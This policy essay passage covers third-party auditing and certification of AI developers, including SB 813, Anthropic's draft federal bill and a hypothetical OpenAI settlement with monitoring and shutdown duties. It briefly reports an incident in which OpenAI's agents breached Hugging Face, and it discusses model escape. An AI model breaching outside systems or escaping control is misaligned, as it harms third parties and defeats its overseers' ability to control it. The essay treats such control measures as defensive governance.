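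Auditing every use of AI would cost too much. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at the Mount Sinai hospital system, told Fathom that hiring outside auditors for every use would be unworkable, but that it is becoming almost standard for high-risk decisions. Small customers also have to accept the seller's terms, and a promise to cover losses is worth only what the seller can pay. According to Athrappully, the Public Citizen complaint cites a November filing in which Anthropic said that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. Contracts are therefore better suited to problems such as faulty patient notes than to catastrophes.

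### Withdrawing a logo and saying why

An endorser can also penalize a company by withdrawing its endorsement, but endorsers rarely do. TRUSTe revoked two certificates in ten years, and Civitai stayed on Thorn's list after a quarter without progress. An endorser that withdraws may lose a fee or its access to the company, and it has to admit that the endorsement was a mistake.

Both sides can reduce this reluctance by agreeing on the trigger in advance. For instance, the company's licence to use the logo could lapse automatically if its annual report is 60 days late, or if it fails to correct a problem within 90 days of an auditor finding it. The endorser would then not have to decide whether to withdraw the logo. A company that kept displaying it would be making a plainly false claim, which the FTC or a state could prosecute, and the endorser could sue for trademark infringement.

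The company should also consent in advance to the endorser publishing its reason for withdrawing. Otherwise the endorser may keep quiet for fear of a defamation suit, and readers cannot tell whether the company broke a safety promise or failed to pay a membership fee. When Y Combinator dropped Delve, Y Combinator's chief executive said that trust had broken down. That statement did not help Delve's customers, who needed to know whether their audits were sound.

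### Should private bodies set the standards and check them?

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that private standards are the best practicable way to govern AI. They mean detailed specifications that companies, academics and civil society groups negotiate and companies then adopt voluntarily. They accept that a perfect regulator would do better, but think it is a mistake to compare private standards with a regulator that does not exist.

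Mueller and Yoo argue, in part, that governments have often chosen technical standards badly. The US government once promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption system that let law enforcement decrypt communications. A researcher found serious flaws, hardly anyone adopted it, and the government abandoned it within a few years. Voluntary standards compete with each other, as when many people expected Bluetooth to become the main way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Regulators can set targets for air pollution and let companies choose how to meet them, but Mueller and Yoo doubt that AI's risks can be measured so simply. They would instead have the government enforce commitments, including by punishing companies that falsely claim to follow a standard.

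They concede that some safety standards cost companies money and bring no immediate benefit, and that companies may drift towards whichever body writes the weakest rules. They reply that fear of regulation, lawsuits and public anger will still make companies behave reasonably well. If the industry abandoned a strict standard that civil society groups had helped to write, the backlash could lead to the regulation the industry wanted to avoid.

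Evidence from other industries makes this reply less convincing. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation, so a weak standard may remove the threat of regulation that was supposed to strengthen it. The Wi-Fi comparison is also flawed, because users notice immediately when a laptop will not connect but cannot tell when a developer has skipped a test for biological weapons risks. Competition may well produce good standards for AI, but somebody still has to check whether companies follow them.

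Fathom, a nonprofit, wants governments to license private organisations to do that checking. The government would set the goal, competing verifiers would develop the tests, and unreliable verifiers would lose their licences. Fathom (2026) praised the use of this design in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November. The office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, says it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The Illinois audit requirement could therefore change before the first audit takes place.

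Critics worry that verifiers would compete on leniency, as certifiers paid by their clients are already tempted to do.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813 would originally have given companies immunity from civil claims over harm caused by their AI if they voluntarily had it certified by a private body, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Within weeks, the bill's author had reduced this immunity to a presumption that the company took reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), only lets a court take an audit into account.

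| Version | What a company would gain if somebody sued it over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Immunity, if its AI was certified |
| May 2025 | A presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove |
| September 2026, as signed | No automatic protection; an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" |

The original offer had a sensible purpose, because companies have little reason to pay for a strict audit that nobody requires. But legal protection can easily outlast the audit that justified it. Suppose a verifier certifies a chatbot in January, the company changes the model in March, and the new version gives a user dangerous medical advice in June. With immunity, the user could have lost because of an audit of the old version, unless the certificate had lapsed with the update. With a presumption, the user would have had to prove carelessness using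 evidence that the company held. Under the final law, the company can show the court its January audit, and the user can respond that it covered the old version.

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", along with procedures for suspending them for reasons such as conflicts of interest or false statements in audit reports. Verifiers may accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

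The law provides for approved auditors but explicitly requires no company to have an audit. Each auditor must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but not on which companies failed, so the state will find it hard to spot an auditor that passes everyone. The removal of the shield makes this less dangerous, because a lenient audit now gives a company evidence that can be contested in court but no longer lets it escape the case.

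### The Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately circulating a federal AI bill in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine frontier developers. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department.

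To stop the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill would also override state rules on third-party audits.

Evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called licensing the bare minimum for preventing a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects this and other reactions. Given Gujarat's experience with certified pollution auditors, Bullock is right to call licensing a minimum, since a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed evaluator.

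Bullock nonetheless thought the bill "pretty reasonable" overall, and better than the FRONTIER Act on giving auditors access to information and employing them continuously. Bullock also saw a possible reason to limit the government's emergency powers, which a president could abuse against a company he disliked. Anthropic has some cause to worry about that, since CNA reports that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Another critic, Nathan Calvin, thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does, because it would take away state courts' powers to block a dangerous model and set an "absurdly high bar" for federal courts to block one.

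Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the reply. Cimino said Anthropic would redraft the section on state laws, partly to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators. The damage thresholds came from California law, and Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. Anthropic was also "still thinking through the options to prevent 'evaluator shopping'" and planned to propose requirements for evaluators soon.

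Anthropic's June framework would give evaluators the unredacted risk report and access to a developer's most capable models. Evaluators would publish a review that said where they disagreed with the company, and would generally be free to publish concerns about its conduct, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). These rules would make a lenient review easier to recognise, but the developer would still engage the evaluator and could still look for a lenient one.

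### Rewriting a vague promise

After Florida asked for a court order against OpenAI in September, company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A pause is a serious step, but Pusateri's statement, as reported, did not identify the models or the safeguards, or say who would decide when the safeguards were in place. OpenAI could therefore add minor safeguards and resume training without breaking its commitment.

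OpenAI and Florida could turn that promise into a duty through a settlement that a court approves and can enforce, such as the hypothetical one below. Its safeguards respond to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face.

| Question | Rewritten duty |
|---|---|
| Who must do what? | OpenAI must block every unapproved internet connection from its test environments, monitor every training run automatically, and be able to shut down all its test agents within 15 minutes. The chief executive must certify in writing that it does. |
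| By when? | Before OpenAI starts or resumes any training run of more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and every 90 days after that |
| What evidence must it keep? | Network logs, monitoring alerts and timed records of shutdown drills, for five years, in storage that OpenAI cannot edit |
| Who checks? | An auditor whom the court picks at random from a list of qualified firms. OpenAI pays a fixed fee through the court, and a second firm repeats a random fifth of the tests. |
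| What does the public see? | Within 30 days, the auditor's finding on each safeguard and a list of any evidence that OpenAI withheld. OpenAI may redact only what the auditor agrees would help an attacker. |
| What does failure cost? | OpenAI stops the training until it passes, and pays $30 million for each day that it trained in breach |

The auditor can now answer most questions by checking a log or running a drill. OpenAI has to make those records as it goes, because it could not reliably reconstruct them after an escape. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) makes the same point about the FRONTIER Act, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

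The penalty needed to deter OpenAI from cheating depends on what it would gain and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose that resuming early is worth $20 million a day and that the auditor has an 80% chance of catching it. The penalty must then exceed $25 million a day, because 80% of $25 million is $20 million. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so cheating would be very profitable even if every day counted as a separate violation.

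Because the three requirements are precise, OpenAI could meet them all and still lose control of a model in a way that nobody had listed. The limit on computing operations would also need regular revision, since developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power. A good settlement would require both sides to reopen the list every year and after any escape.

OpenAI could also fairly complain if it alone had to accept these terms while its competitors kept making vague promises. Pusateri said the company wanted policies that apply to the entire industry, "not just one company". A legislature could do this by imposing the same duties on every frontier developer.
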